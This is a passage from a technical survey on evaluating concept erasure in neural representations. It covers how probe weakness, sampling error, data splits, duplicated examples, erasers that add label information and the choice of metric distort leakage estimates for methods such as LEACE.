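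LEACE produces only one result, so there is no lucky one to pick. But this kind of luck hides only a point or two of leakage, so it can't explain most of the drop in average leakage that Avitan and colleagues report, from 18.6 points after LEACE to about zero with their strongest variant.

A more serious concern is that the probe used to evaluate the result is weaker than the network that guides the edits. The probe has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps for the network. By the time an eraser has repeatedly made the larger network fail, it will often have made the smaller one fail too.

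Simai and colleagues train each eraser with five random seeds and report the seed with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage, with leakage again measured by the judging probe. They apply the same rule to competing methods, so the comparison between methods is less biased than the absolute numbers. Some seeds may really erase better, and a user could deploy one of those, but the part of the advantage that came from noise will not carry over to new data. Öztürk and colleagues also pick each method's best settings on the test sets, and acknowledge that this favours methods with more settings to choose from.

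### Checks that expose a weak probe

The easiest check is to run the probe on the unedited vectors. If it cannot recover the concept there, its failure after erasure is not evidence that the concept was removed. Comparing several probes before erasure is better, because a probe's score can look good but be far below another's, as logistic regression's was on the face vectors. But this check only tests whether a probe can find the strong signal present before the edit. A gradient-trained linear probe would probably pass it on the image vectors of Sharma and Khattar and then miss the weaker signal that LEACE left.

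Planting a known signal in the *erased* vectors is a harder test. It works as follows:

1. Give the erased vectors new labels at random, so that nothing in them can predict the labels except by luck.
2. Choose a direction and shift each vector slightly along it, one way for one label and the opposite way for the other.
3. Train the probe exactly as in the real evaluation, with the same number of labels, and see how well it predicts the random labels on held-out vectors.
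4. Repeat with smaller shifts until the probe no longer beats chance.

The evaluator knows how much of a planted signal the probe should find. If the vectors are roughly normal along the chosen direction, shifting them a quarter of a standard deviation each way makes an accuracy of at least 59.9% possible. A probe that scores 51% on the planted signal could not have detected real leakage of the same kind and size, so its chance-level result on the actual concept rules out only larger leakage.

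Different signals test for different failures. Shifting the vectors along a direction with very little variance tests for the failure that Sharma and Khattar measured. To test for nonlinear leakage, the evaluator can leave the means alone and stretch the vectors threefold along one direction for one of the labels. If the vectors are normally distributed along that direction, this recreates the narrow and wide classes, for which 74.2% accuracy is possible. Passing one of these tests shows only that the probe can detect that kind of signal. A probe can detect every shift and still miss a concept that depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

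Random restarts test whether the probe was optimised well. Simai and colleagues train each probe three times from different starting weights and count the highest accuracy as the leakage. If the three scores differ by several points, a fourth run might well score higher. Similar scores are less informative, since a linear probe that trains slowly will stop at roughly the same poor solution every time. The evaluator should pick the best restart on separate validation examples and then score it once on the test set, because taking the highest of several noisy test scores would overstate the leakage.

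One probe should stay out of the tuning. After fixing the eraser, its settings and its stopping point, the developer trains a probe from a different family and scores it on examples not used in those choices. If it does clearly better than the probe used for tuning, the earlier leakage figure was too low. The check works only once per probe, because once the developer changes the eraser in response to the result, that probe has become part of the tuning.

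## How well an eraser holds on data it was not fitted to

LEACE equalises the class means of its fitting data, so a linear probe trained and tested on those data scores at chance, even when the eraser works badly on data from other people. The optimal linear probe predicts a constant, which gives everyone the same score and so an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

An eraser can appear to remove a concept that does not exist when it is tested on the data it was fitted to. Suppose an engineer labels 500 vectors of 768 numbers each by tossing a coin. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can normally fit any labelling, so it scores 100% on the unedited vectors. Once LEACE equalises the means of the two groups, the probe can only predict the larger group, and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

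If a probe is trained on the same data the eraser was fitted to, testing it on new examples does not show whether the erasure holds there, because a probe that has learned to predict a constant will predict it for every example. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) erased speaker identity from the vectors of HuBERT, a speech model, and trained a linear probe to tell forty speakers apart. When they fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same speech, the probe scored 2.7% on further speech by the same people, no better than always naming the most common speaker. When they fitted the eraser on forty other speakers, the probe scored 54.4%.

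### How much a linear eraser leaves behind

For two classes, LEACE estimates the difference between the class means and subtracts a multiple of it from each vector. The true difference in new data is δ, but the eraser uses an estimate, δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling error. He and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude argument for how much of δ survives. They assume that both classes are normal with the same covariance, and they use whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. Let n be the number of fitting examples, d the number of dimensions and p the share of examples in the first class.

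1. The first class's estimated mean has an error variance of 1/(np) in each coordinate, and the second class's has 1/(n(1 − p)). The variance of the difference is their sum, 1/(np(1 − p)).
2. Over all d coordinates, the squared length of ξ is therefore about d/(np(1 − p)).
3. The eraser removes everything along δ + ξ. Since δ equals (δ + ξ) − ξ, the only part of δ that survives is the part of −ξ perpendicular to the erased direction. That is nearly all of ξ, because the error is spread over d coordinates and the eraser removes one.

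The squared distance between the class means on new data is then

Δ² ≈ d / (np(1 − p)).

The amount of concept signal left in held-out data does not depend on how strong the signal was originally. A stronger signal makes the eraser's estimated direction more accurate, but the remaining angular error is multiplied by a larger difference between the class means, and the two effects cancel.

To turn the distance into an AUROC, take one random person from each class and score both along the leftover direction. The scores differ by Δ on average, with variance 2, so the best linear score ranks the pair correctly with probability

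AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2) = Φ(√(d / (2np(1 − p)))).

This is a ceiling. A real probe has to estimate the leftover direction from its own examples and will usually do worse. For vectors of 768 numbers, the ceilings are:

| Fitting examples | Concept in 50% | Concept in 5% | Concept in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

When p is small, np(1 − p) is roughly the number of examples in the rare class, so collecting more of the common class barely helps. He et al. had this problem with chest X-rays. They fitted a variant of LEACE that applies the same edit to all patients and equalises the class means within each diagnosis. In the group without a collapsed lung, only about 100 fitting images showed a chest tube, the concept to be erased. On other patients in that group, logistic regression still detected tubes after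 erasure, with an AUROC of 0.651. When they fitted the eraser on the same images they scored, and trained the probe on different patients, the AUROC was 0.502.

The formula assumes a concept that is strong compared with the sampling error. Without that assumption, the same geometry gives

1/Δ² ≈ 1/|δ|² + np(1 − p)/d.

An eraser may barely remove a weak concept. For example, suppose the best linear score detects a concept with an AUROC of 0.80 before the edit, and the eraser is fitted on 1,000 balanced examples with 768 dimensions. After the edit, a linear score can still reach up to about 0.76 on new data, because the direction the eraser removed is mostly noise.

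### The formula against measured leakage

He and colleagues measured this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They took 768-number vectors from four image models and erased one attribute at a time, for 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to be erased. Each eraser had roughly 93,000 fitting images. For a balanced attribute, the formula puts the ceiling at 0.55. The averages over the 85 pairs, which differ a little between the four models, were:

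| Probe after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and tested on the fitting data | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, held-out people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Multilayer perceptron, held-out people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The agreement between 0.55 and the second row is partly luck. The linear probes were trained on about 23,000 images, which is enough to estimate the leftover direction only roughly. Under the same assumptions, such a probe should reach about 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.55 for one present in 5% of images, so for most attributes the measured leakage is somewhat higher than sampling error would explain.

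One likely reason is that the images are not independent. The dataset has about twenty per person, and twenty photographs of one face are less useful for fitting an eraser than photographs of twenty different faces. If the vectors of two photographs of the same person have a correlation of 0.1, and the attribute never changes within a person, the error variance is 2.9 times as large as the formula assumes. That would raise the expected score for a balanced attribute from 0.52 to 0.54. The n in the formula is better read as the number of independent examples, which for some concepts is close to the number of people.

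The multilayer perceptron's score instead comes from the nonlinear signal, which LEACE would leave in place even with unlimited fitting data. On CelebA, the failure to generalise accounts for about 0.05 of AUROC, and the restriction to linear erasure accounts for well over 0.30. The same study also finds a separate problem, leakage among people who share a task label.

An eraser generalises less well when it is fitted to fewer examples. Sharma and Khattar fitted LEACE to 512-number image vectors, and a linear probe still reached 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy on held-out images. They used double precision, so rounding did not cause this. Their main experiments use 4,000 balanced images for the eraser and 4,000 for the attacker. If this experiment did too, the formula gives a ceiling of 64% and an expected accuracy of about 60% for a trained probe, close to what they found.

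Sampling error does not explain every case. Naowarat and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's vectors of the biographies, using one portion to fit the eraser, a second to train the probe and a third to test it. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 58.6%, but always guessing the more common gender would have scored 53.5%. Even with 100,000 independent biographies to fit the eraser, sampling error would leave a linear probe at most about one point above that baseline, and this probe was five points above it. The gap was fifteen points for a version of BERT trained further to predict occupations. Naowarat and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The three portions may differ systematically, or some of the leakage may be rounding error of the kind Sharma and Khattar found.

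### More dimensions than examples

LEACE uses the covariance matrix of the vectors as well as the class means, and its estimate of that matrix is poor when there are few examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. The formula in *LEACE* then uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores every direction in which the fitting examples do not vary. A common alternative is shrinkage, which makes the estimated matrix invertible by averaging it with a multiple of the identity matrix.

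A better covariance estimate does not reduce leakage to the best linear probe. Whatever matrix the eraser uses, the edit destroys one direction, the estimated mean difference, and a linear probe can still compute any score of the original vector that does not depend on that direction. The ceiling is therefore the same for every matrix, and it holds even when d exceeds n. With as many balanced examples as dimensions, Δ is 2 and the ceiling for a strong concept is 0.92.

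Naowarat and colleagues report results that support this. They also tested an eraser that removes the same direction without using the covariance of the vectors. It left gender accuracy at 58.6% on the original BERT vectors, the same as LEACE, and both erasers left it at 54.4% on the forty unseen speakers.

Shrinking the covariance estimate limits the damage to other information. LEACE uses a linear prediction of a vector's class to decide how far to move it, and a poor covariance estimate makes that prediction erratic on new examples. For normally distributed data with d dimensions and n fitting examples, the variance of the edit on new vectors without shrinkage is 1/(1 − d/n) times what it would be with the true covariance. This factor is 2 when n = 2d and grows without limit as n falls towards d. Shrinkage may also change the score of a probe that penalizes large weights, because the penalty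 depends on the scale of the vectors. The signal then becomes easier or harder for the probe to find, although the amount of signal stays the same.

### Data from a different source

More fitting data of the same kind will not help if the eraser is used on data where the concept lies in a different direction. Suppose the class means are four standard deviations apart, and on the new data the difference between them points 10° away from the direction the eraser removed. The leftover distance is 4 sin 10° ≈ 0.69 standard deviations, which allows an AUROC of 0.69 no matter how many examples the eraser was fitted to.

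Speaker identity is an extreme case, because each new speaker is a new class. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers instead of forty and still removed forty dimensions. A linear probe's accuracy on unseen speakers fell from 54.4% to 39.7%. They had to remove 700 of the 768 dimensions to bring it down to 3.7%, which tripled the error rate for recognising speech sounds from 12.2% to 36.6%. A gender eraser should transfer better because the two labels are the same in every dataset, but one fitted on web biographies may still miss part of what distinguishes men's and women's job applications.

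Refitting the eraser on half of its data helps to distinguish sampling error from a shift between the data sets. If sampling error dominates, the squared leftover distance should roughly double and the probe's score should rise clearly. If both hardly change, the cause is probably a shift between the data sets or a fault in the fitting, such as rounding, and collecting more of the same data is unlikely to help.

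### Scores below chance

A probe can score well below chance if the evaluator erases the concept from the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts. Erasure makes the class means equal over the whole set, so if they differ slightly in one direction in the training part, they must differ in the opposite direction in the test part. A probe that learns the training difference is therefore wrong more often than right on the test part.

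If a share f of the vectors goes to training the probe and the rest to testing it, with the same class balance in both, the Gaussian assumptions give an expected AUROC of about

Φ(−√(f·d / (2(1 − f)·np(1 − p)))).

With 10,000 balanced vectors of 768 numbers, a half-and-half split gives about 0.35. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths and tests on the remaining tenth, gives about 0.12. The effect is a property of the arithmetic, so it occurs even without a real concept.

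Neuroimaging researchers encountered this problem earlier. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict people's gender from brain scans without relying on brain size, which differs between men and women on average. They used regression to remove the part of each feature that brain size could predict. When they fitted the regression on the whole data set before splitting it, accuracy fell significantly below chance in all their white matter analyses and some of their grey matter analyses. When they fitted it only on the training part of each fold, every result was back above chance.

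Snoek and colleagues then simulated data in which the features had no relation to the label. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it fell as they added features or made the subtracted variable more similar to the label. With 1,000 features and a variable perfectly correlated with the label, which amounts to erasing the label itself, accuracy reached 0%. They traced this to joint regression, which makes the correlations between features and label smaller than they would be by chance. As a result, a feature that correlates positively with the label in the training part tends to correlate negatively with it in the test part.

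A score of 0.12 at least looks wrong. A milder downward bias is more dangerous because it can cancel out real leakage and produce a score near 0.5.

The bias also means that a hospital sharing its vectors cannot rely on fitting the eraser to exactly the vectors it will release, even though the guarantee then covers all of them. An attacker who knows the concept for half of the patients can train a probe on that half and reverse its predictions for the other half. In the example with 10,000 vectors, this turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65. The chest X-ray test that gave 0.502 does not cover this attack, because the attacker's training patients were not part of the fitting data.

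### Dividing the data

What a linear probe will find after LEACE depends on which of its examples the eraser has already used:

| The eraser's fitting data include | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The probe's training data | Chance on any test set |
| The test data only | Close to chance |
| Both, split after erasure | Below chance |
| Neither | The real leakage on new data |

The repair that worked for Snoek and colleagues falls into the first row when the thing to be removed is the label itself. Fitting within each fold is sound for a nuisance variable such as brain size. *Family lexicon*, a later brain-decoding study, uses it to remove the effect of the length of people's names. An eraser of gender fitted on the probe's training data, however, leaves a linear gender probe with nothing to learn. Concept erasure therefore needs at least one more division of the data than ordinary cross-validation:

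1. *Eraser data* serve to fit the eraser and choose its settings.
2. *Probe training data* pass through the finished eraser, and the probe learns from the result.
3. *Probe selection data* decide when to stop training and which probe to keep.
4. *Test data* produce the reported score, once.

He and colleagues follow this plan within five-fold cross-validation. In each fold they set aside a fifth of the people for testing, assign 80% of the rest to the eraser and 20% to the attacker, and hold back a tenth of each group for selection. Using a separate selection set inside each fold is called nested cross-validation. In *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) recommend it for tuning a classifier without biasing its final score, though they found that sensible default settings sometimes do better than tuning. They also advise repeating random splits, because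 leaving out one example at a time gives unstable estimates.

The four sets should not share any people, or any sources if one source contributes many examples. Training the probe on people who are also in the test set makes the leakage look too large, as in the face data. Fitting the eraser on them makes the leakage look too small, because the eraser is then partly fitted to their vectors.

Overlap between training and test data also distorts comparisons between methods. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examined brain-recording studies in which the same stimulus appears in both sets. The highest-scoring models were overestimated the most, and a one-point lead between models corresponded to a real lead of about three quarters of a point. An evaluator who expects the eraser to be used on data from new hospitals or websites should also keep whole hospitals or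 websites out of the data used to fit it.

The test result also depends on how much of the data was used to fit the eraser. An engineer may test an eraser fitted on 60% of the available examples and then deploy one fitted on all of them. If sampling error is the main problem, the deployed eraser's squared leftover distance will be about 60% of the tested one's, so the test overstates the deployed eraser's leakage. Because the deployed eraser was fitted partly on the test data, checking it directly requires fresh data.

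## Leftover signal created by the test or by the eraser

Spurious leakage can come from a quirk of one data collection, a mark left by the eraser itself, a copied example or plain luck.

### Patterns peculiar to one sample

Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probes on tweets from the same collections. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) asked whether the leftover signal would also appear in other text. A phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender almost anywhere, but many other words correlate with gender or age in only one collection, sometimes by accident.

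They reran the gender and age experiments but not the race ones. With only 436 users behind those labels and up to 1,000 tweets from each, a random split can put one person's tweets on both sides. Barrett and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 test tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They also applied the same probes, without retraining, to tweets from other sources and to other kinds of text. Guessing would score 50% throughout:

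| Test data | Age, ordinary training | Age, adversarial training | Gender, ordinary training | Gender, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
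| Other social media | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

After adversarial training, the probes in the original experiment scored 57.3% for age and 58.5% for gender. Author overlap seems to explain only about a point of the drop to 53.45% and 53.74%. The rerun had already found 2.6 points less leakage for age and 3.9 less for gender on the original development tweets. Barrett and colleagues tentatively attributed this difference to having less training data.

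Outside the original collection, most scores were close to 50%. They concluded that the 2018 leakage came from spurious correlations in a small sample. Two results don't fit that conclusion well. The age probe scored 55.12% on blogs, higher than on its own collection, and the gender probe scored 52.57% on the tweets by 100 new authors.

The second of these is hard to interpret because each author contributed about 500 of the sample's 49,600 tweets. If the tweets were independent, the standard error would be 0.22 points, and 52.57% would be eleven standard errors above chance. But if the probe's successes on one author's tweets had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, and the result would be only slightly more than two standard errors above chance. The same caution applies to the first row of the table, because its 10,000 tweets probably come from fewer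 than thirty people.

The results for ordinary training suggest that a probe's failure to transfer does not show that the information is absent. The age probe reached 67.86% on new authors from its own collection, so those vectors clearly encoded age, but it scored no more than 51.03% on any other kind of text. Either the vectors of blogs and reviews contain little age information, or they contain it in a form that a probe trained on tweets cannot use.

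Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a clear case of the second kind. They trained probes on a language model's internal vectors to predict whether its answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one probe scored 0.63 on short answers when trained on data from the same source, but 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset did well, so the information was still there and only its relation to the vectors had changed.

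The control is to train a new probe on part of the new sample and test it on other authors from that sample. If it also scores 50%, that is much stronger evidence that the information is absent. Barrett and colleagues do not report this test. Their results support their point that testing within one collection cannot establish leakage beyond it. But a probe's failure to transfer is not enough evidence for their further claim that the leftover signal would not bias the model's decisions on new samples.

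They also report that their probes scored about 50% on a copy of the data with shuffled labels, which they take as a sign that the probes were not too expressive. But they list the shuffled data only as a test set, and any classifier scores about 50% on random test labels. The control task described earlier, which gives each person a random label, works only if the probe also *trains* on those labels.

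The evidence for race is stronger. Elazar and Goldberg applied their probe to 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and it scored 59.7%, compared with 56.0% on the original development set. These tweets came from the same corpus, so the check doesn't show whether the result holds for other kinds of text. The probe probably did well partly because the race labels came from a model that used the words of the tweets, which ties the labels to vocabulary throughout the corpus. The dispute is therefore about age and gender, and the finding that race survived adversarial training still stands for that corpus.

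### Erasers that write the label into the data

An eraser that applies the same function to every vector cannot add information about the concept, because its output depends only on the vector. Ordinary LEACE works this way, since it needs labels for fitting but not for editing. An eraser that uses each example's label to edit its vector can add information, because its output also depends on the label.

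QLEACE, the quadratic eraser that Quirke and Belrose built, works this way:

1. It computes the mean and covariance matrix of each class.
2. It finds the common mean and covariance that all the classes can be given with the least total movement.
3. For each class, it computes the linear map that turns the class's own covariance into the common one.
4. It looks up the label of each image and applies the map for that class.

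A single pixel is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the pixel is always 0 or 1, and that it is 1 in half the images of class A and a fifth of the images of class B. With equally common classes, the best probe is right 65% of the time. QLEACE gives both classes a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which changes the values as follows:

| | Original 0 becomes | Original 1 becomes |
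|---|---|---|
| Class A | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Class B | 0.125 | 1.25 |

The means and variances now match, as intended, but the two classes no longer share any values. A nearest-neighbour probe would therefore identify every image correctly, whereas the best possible accuracy before the erasure was 65%.

Real images have thousands of pixels with many possible values, and only some networks detect the mark. Quirke and Belrose measured online codelength, which is lower when a label is easier to learn. On a standard set of small photographs, QLEACE raised the codelength from 7.14 to 11.41 for a simple feedforward network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network.

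The results also depended on training time. The sudden drop in loss described earlier came only after about sixteen passes through the data. Until then, QLEACE had slowed the modern networks more than any other eraser, so an evaluator who stopped training after ten passes would have concluded that it was the most effective.

A probe that does better after erasure than before is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the eraser added information. Quirke and Belrose built an approximate version of the eraser that applies the same edit to every image, so it cannot add label information. ConvNeXt's codelength still fell slightly, from 5.09 to 4.92, presumably because the edit made the existing information easier to learn.

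A more direct control is to edit some test images using randomly drawn labels. If a probe trained on normally edited images then predicts the random labels, it is detecting signal that the eraser added. This leakage does not measure what survived from the original vectors, but anyone with the edited vectors and enough labels to train a probe can still exploit it.

### Confound removal that leaks the confound

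Medical researchers have encountered the same problem with *confound regression*, which subtracts from each feature whatever a linear model can predict from a nuisance variable such as age. For a variable with two values, this means subtracting each group's mean. *LEACE* derives the same operation, apart from a constant shift, as the smallest edit that removes all covariance with the concept when the eraser is given every example's label.

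In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested the extreme case, in which the variable to be removed is also the label the classifier predicts. A small decision tree predicted with an AUROC of 0.75 which bank customers would open a term deposit. After the researchers regressed the label out of the features, the AUROC rose to 0.98, although the typical feature still correlated at 0.99 with its original version.

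The rise came from information that the regression itself supplied, not from a real signal uncovered by removing noise. Hamdan and colleagues showed this by shuffling each feature across customers before the regression, which destroys any real relation to the label. The tree then scored 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it. Across ten benchmark datasets, the regression step improved decision trees on eight and neural networks on seven. Logistic regression did worse after this step, as expected when the class means are equal.

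One cause, seen in the pixel example, is that subtracting slightly different group means from a feature with only a few possible values gives each group its own set of values. In one simulation, a two-valued feature that was perfectly balanced between the groups leaked nothing, but swapping two of its values within each fold raised the AUROC after regression to 1.00. Skewed or two-peaked features can also leak, because subtracting the means may separate the bulk of the two distributions.

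The first cause should matter less for a language model's vectors because their coordinates rarely repeat exactly. But some networks produce many exact zeros, and subtracting a class mean would turn each zero into a number that identifies the class.

Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage in a realistic medical task, diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from the speech of 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and depression scores raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing depression alone raised it to 0.91. When they shuffled the speech features before removing depression, the AUROC was still 0.84. A clinic using this classifier might think it had excluded depression when many of the diagnoses depended on it.

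*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a similar but small improvement after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to leakage. An improvement alone is weaker evidence of leakage than a shuffling test, because removing a confound can also uncover a real signal.

The equivalent control for concept erasure is to shuffle the vectors among the examples while leaving the labels in place, then erase and probe as usual. If the probe reliably beats chance, the eraser has added label information to the vectors. A chance-level score is less conclusive. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a leak that independent shuffling missed because the leak depended on the feature having a different distribution in each group. Shuffling only within groups preserved those distributions and revealed the leak.

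### Copies on both sides of the split

If an example appears in both the training and test data, a probe can get it right by remembering its label. Suppose a share q of the test examples have exact copies with the same label in the training data, and the probe guesses on the rest. With balanced classes its accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2 = 50% + q/2,

so copies of a tenth of the test set would create five points of spurious leakage.

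Such duplication occurs even in standard benchmarks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a widely used collection of time-series datasets, and found test examples identical to training examples in 17 of its 128 datasets. In one dataset, 37% of the test set duplicated training examples. Removing the copies lowered a standard classifier's accuracy on several datasets.

Copies can also appear when different texts produce the same vector. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained probes to tell apart two versions of a language model that should not have differed in any relevant way, and got an AUROC suspiciously close to 1. Some short or formulaic answers produced identical vectors, and the cross-validation put copies in both training and test folds. When Zolfaghari kept all copies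 of a vector in the same fold, the AUROC remained between 0.99 and 1.00, so the copies were apparently not the main reason for the high score. Zolfaghari attributes it to traces that any fine-tuning leaves.

When near-copies have opposite labels, splitting them between the training and test sets lowers the probe's accuracy instead of raising it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that stores each question in two versions with opposite labels. A random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe's accuracy was 24.4%. Keeping both versions in the same set raised it to 56%. A gender evaluation that uses biographies with the pronouns swapped could have the same problem, especially after erasure has made the two versions nearly identical.

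The control is to search for copies among the vectors as well as the texts, keep each group of copies on one side of the split, and see whether the score changes.

### Reporting the best of many probes

Reporting the highest test score among many probes overstates leakage, as noted earlier, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 probes on 500 balanced test examples, and none of them can predict the concept at all. Each accuracy has a standard error of

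√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points.

The highest of 20 independent normal values averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best probe will score about 54.2% on average. One time in twenty, it will score 56.3% or more. With 5,000 test examples, the average inflation shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.3.

Real probes tend to make similar predictions, which reduces the effect. If each pair of the 20 probes agrees on three quarters of the examples, their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the average inflation is about 3 points, which is still enough to make a complete erasure look incomplete.

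The choice of layer has the same effect as the choice of probe. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed several layers of models trained on brain recordings. Picking the best layer by its score on the test data, instead of on separate validation data, raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

Choosing both the probe and the layer on separate data, as in the four-way division described earlier, removes this inflation. If there are too few examples for another split, the evaluator can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole search each time, including the choice of the best probe. This shows how high the best score tends to be when there is no signal. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses both controls in a search over 1,089 locations in a language model.

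Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows that the right AUROC baseline can be well above 0.5. The study used a language model's internal activations to tell 42 famous names from 42 invented ones. When the labels were shuffled and the best layer was chosen again for each run, one run in twenty reached an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74 or higher. The real scores were far above this, at 0.95 or more. But in an erasure test with the same sample size and layer search, a leftover AUROC of 0.65 would not be evidence of leakage.

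## Scores for reporting leftover predictability

A single probe can show heavy leakage on one score and almost none on another. Suppose 10% of a set of chest X-rays show a chest tube, and a probe gives each erased vector a number. The numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in both groups, but average 1.19 higher for X-rays with a tube. With the best threshold for each kind of accuracy and correct probabilities for the log loss, the results are:

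| Score | This probe | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Log loss | 0.384 bits | 0.469 bits |

### What each score hides

*Accuracy over the majority baseline* is the share of correct predictions minus the share of the most common class. It understates leakage about rare concepts. Only one X-ray in ten has a tube, so the probe should predict a tube only when its number is at least 2.44 above the average for X-rays without one. About 10.5% of the X-rays with a tube pass that threshold, as do 0.7% of the others. The probe is therefore only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than always answering "no tube".

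Accuracy can mislead when it is reported without the majority baseline. Simai and colleagues report 64.1% for a neural network on one set of erased tweet vectors and 57.3% for nearest neighbours on another. The majority baselines are 63.1% and 50.1%, so the classifiers exceed them by 1.0 and 7.2 points, and the lower accuracy represents about seven times as much leakage.

*Balanced accuracy* gives every class equal weight. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) rescales it to 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. The chest-tube probe scores 0.45. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare the concept is. At the best threshold, the probe flags 72.4% of the X-rays with a tube and 27.6% of those without, but X-rays without a tube are nine times as common, so only 23% of the flagged X-rays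 have one.

Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, and is only 54.9% at the threshold that maximises ordinary accuracy. A probe trained without class weights will end up near that threshold by default. *Operational Abstractions* weights the classes for its linear probes but not for its neural network, so the network's figure may be too low where the classes are unequal in size.

*AUROC* needs no threshold and does not depend on class shares, so it would still be 0.80 if half the X-rays had a tube. However, it can be close to chance even when there is severe leakage about a few people. If a probe ranks 2% of the positive examples above every negative one and knows nothing about the rest, its AUROC is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, where chance is 0.50. The share of positives that the probe finds at a very low false-positive rate would reveal this leakage. AUROC over the whole test set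 can also differ from AUROC within groups that share a task label, which He and colleagues report separately.

*Log loss below the constant predictor* is how much lower the probe's log loss is than that of a predictor that always gives the class shares as probabilities. Here the difference is 0.085 bits, or 18% of the labels' entropy, and it can also be read as an amount of usable information. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the probabilities as well as the ranking. If the evaluator trains the same probe with balanced class weights, the probe predicts as though half the X-rays showed tubes. Its log loss rises to 0.78 bits, far worse than the constant predictor's, although it ranks the X-rays exactly as before. Subtracting ln 9 from its log-odds brings the log loss back to 0.384 bits. A log loss no better than the constant predictor's is therefore weak evidence of erasure until the evaluator has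 checked the probabilities.

*The share of the original signal retained* is

(score after − chance) / (score before − chance).

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which removes knowledge of chosen topics from language models, uses this ratio for four-option questions, with chance at 25%, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The correction for chance is essential because without it, a balanced two-class probe that falls from 95% to 50% would appear to retain 53% of the signal. The limits turn every below-chance score into a zero. The ratio also doesn't show how much signal there was originally, since falls from 90% to 70% and from 52% to 51% both leave half.

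The share retained also depends on the choice of score. Suppose an eraser lowers the AUROC for chest tubes from 0.95 to 0.80, with normally distributed numbers before and after. The share retained is then 67% by AUROC, 59% by balanced accuracy and 9% by accuracy over the majority baseline.

### Equal class means do not fix accuracy or AUROC

As the narrow and wide classes showed, the guarantee in *LEACE* does not cover accuracy, because counting errors is not a convex loss. It also does not cover AUROC, which compares the scores of pairs of examples and ignores the size of the difference.

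For example, suppose that along one direction every member of class A has the value 0, while 80% of class B have −1 and the other 20% have +4. Both classes average 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. But a random member of A ranks above a random member of B 80% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.80. With equal classes, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 90% of examples correctly.

*LEACE* also describes equal means as statistical parity for every linear classifier, but this parity holds only for the average scores. In this example, the threshold puts 80% of B and none of A on one side.

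Logistic regression would not normally find this threshold, because it learns a weight of zero when the means are exactly equal. On data the eraser was not fitted to, the means differ slightly and the probe learns a small weight. This hardly changes the log loss, but AUROC depends on the weight's sign and not its size, so it jumps to 0.80 or 0.20. Real vectors have many other directions that obscure this effect, but the effect is still a reason to report log loss alongside AUROC when the eraser is linear.

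### When chance is the wrong zero point

Chance is the right reference if the aim is to stop anyone from inferring the concept, but it can be wrong if the aim is to remove what a model learned, because a model that never learned the concept may still produce vectors that reveal it.

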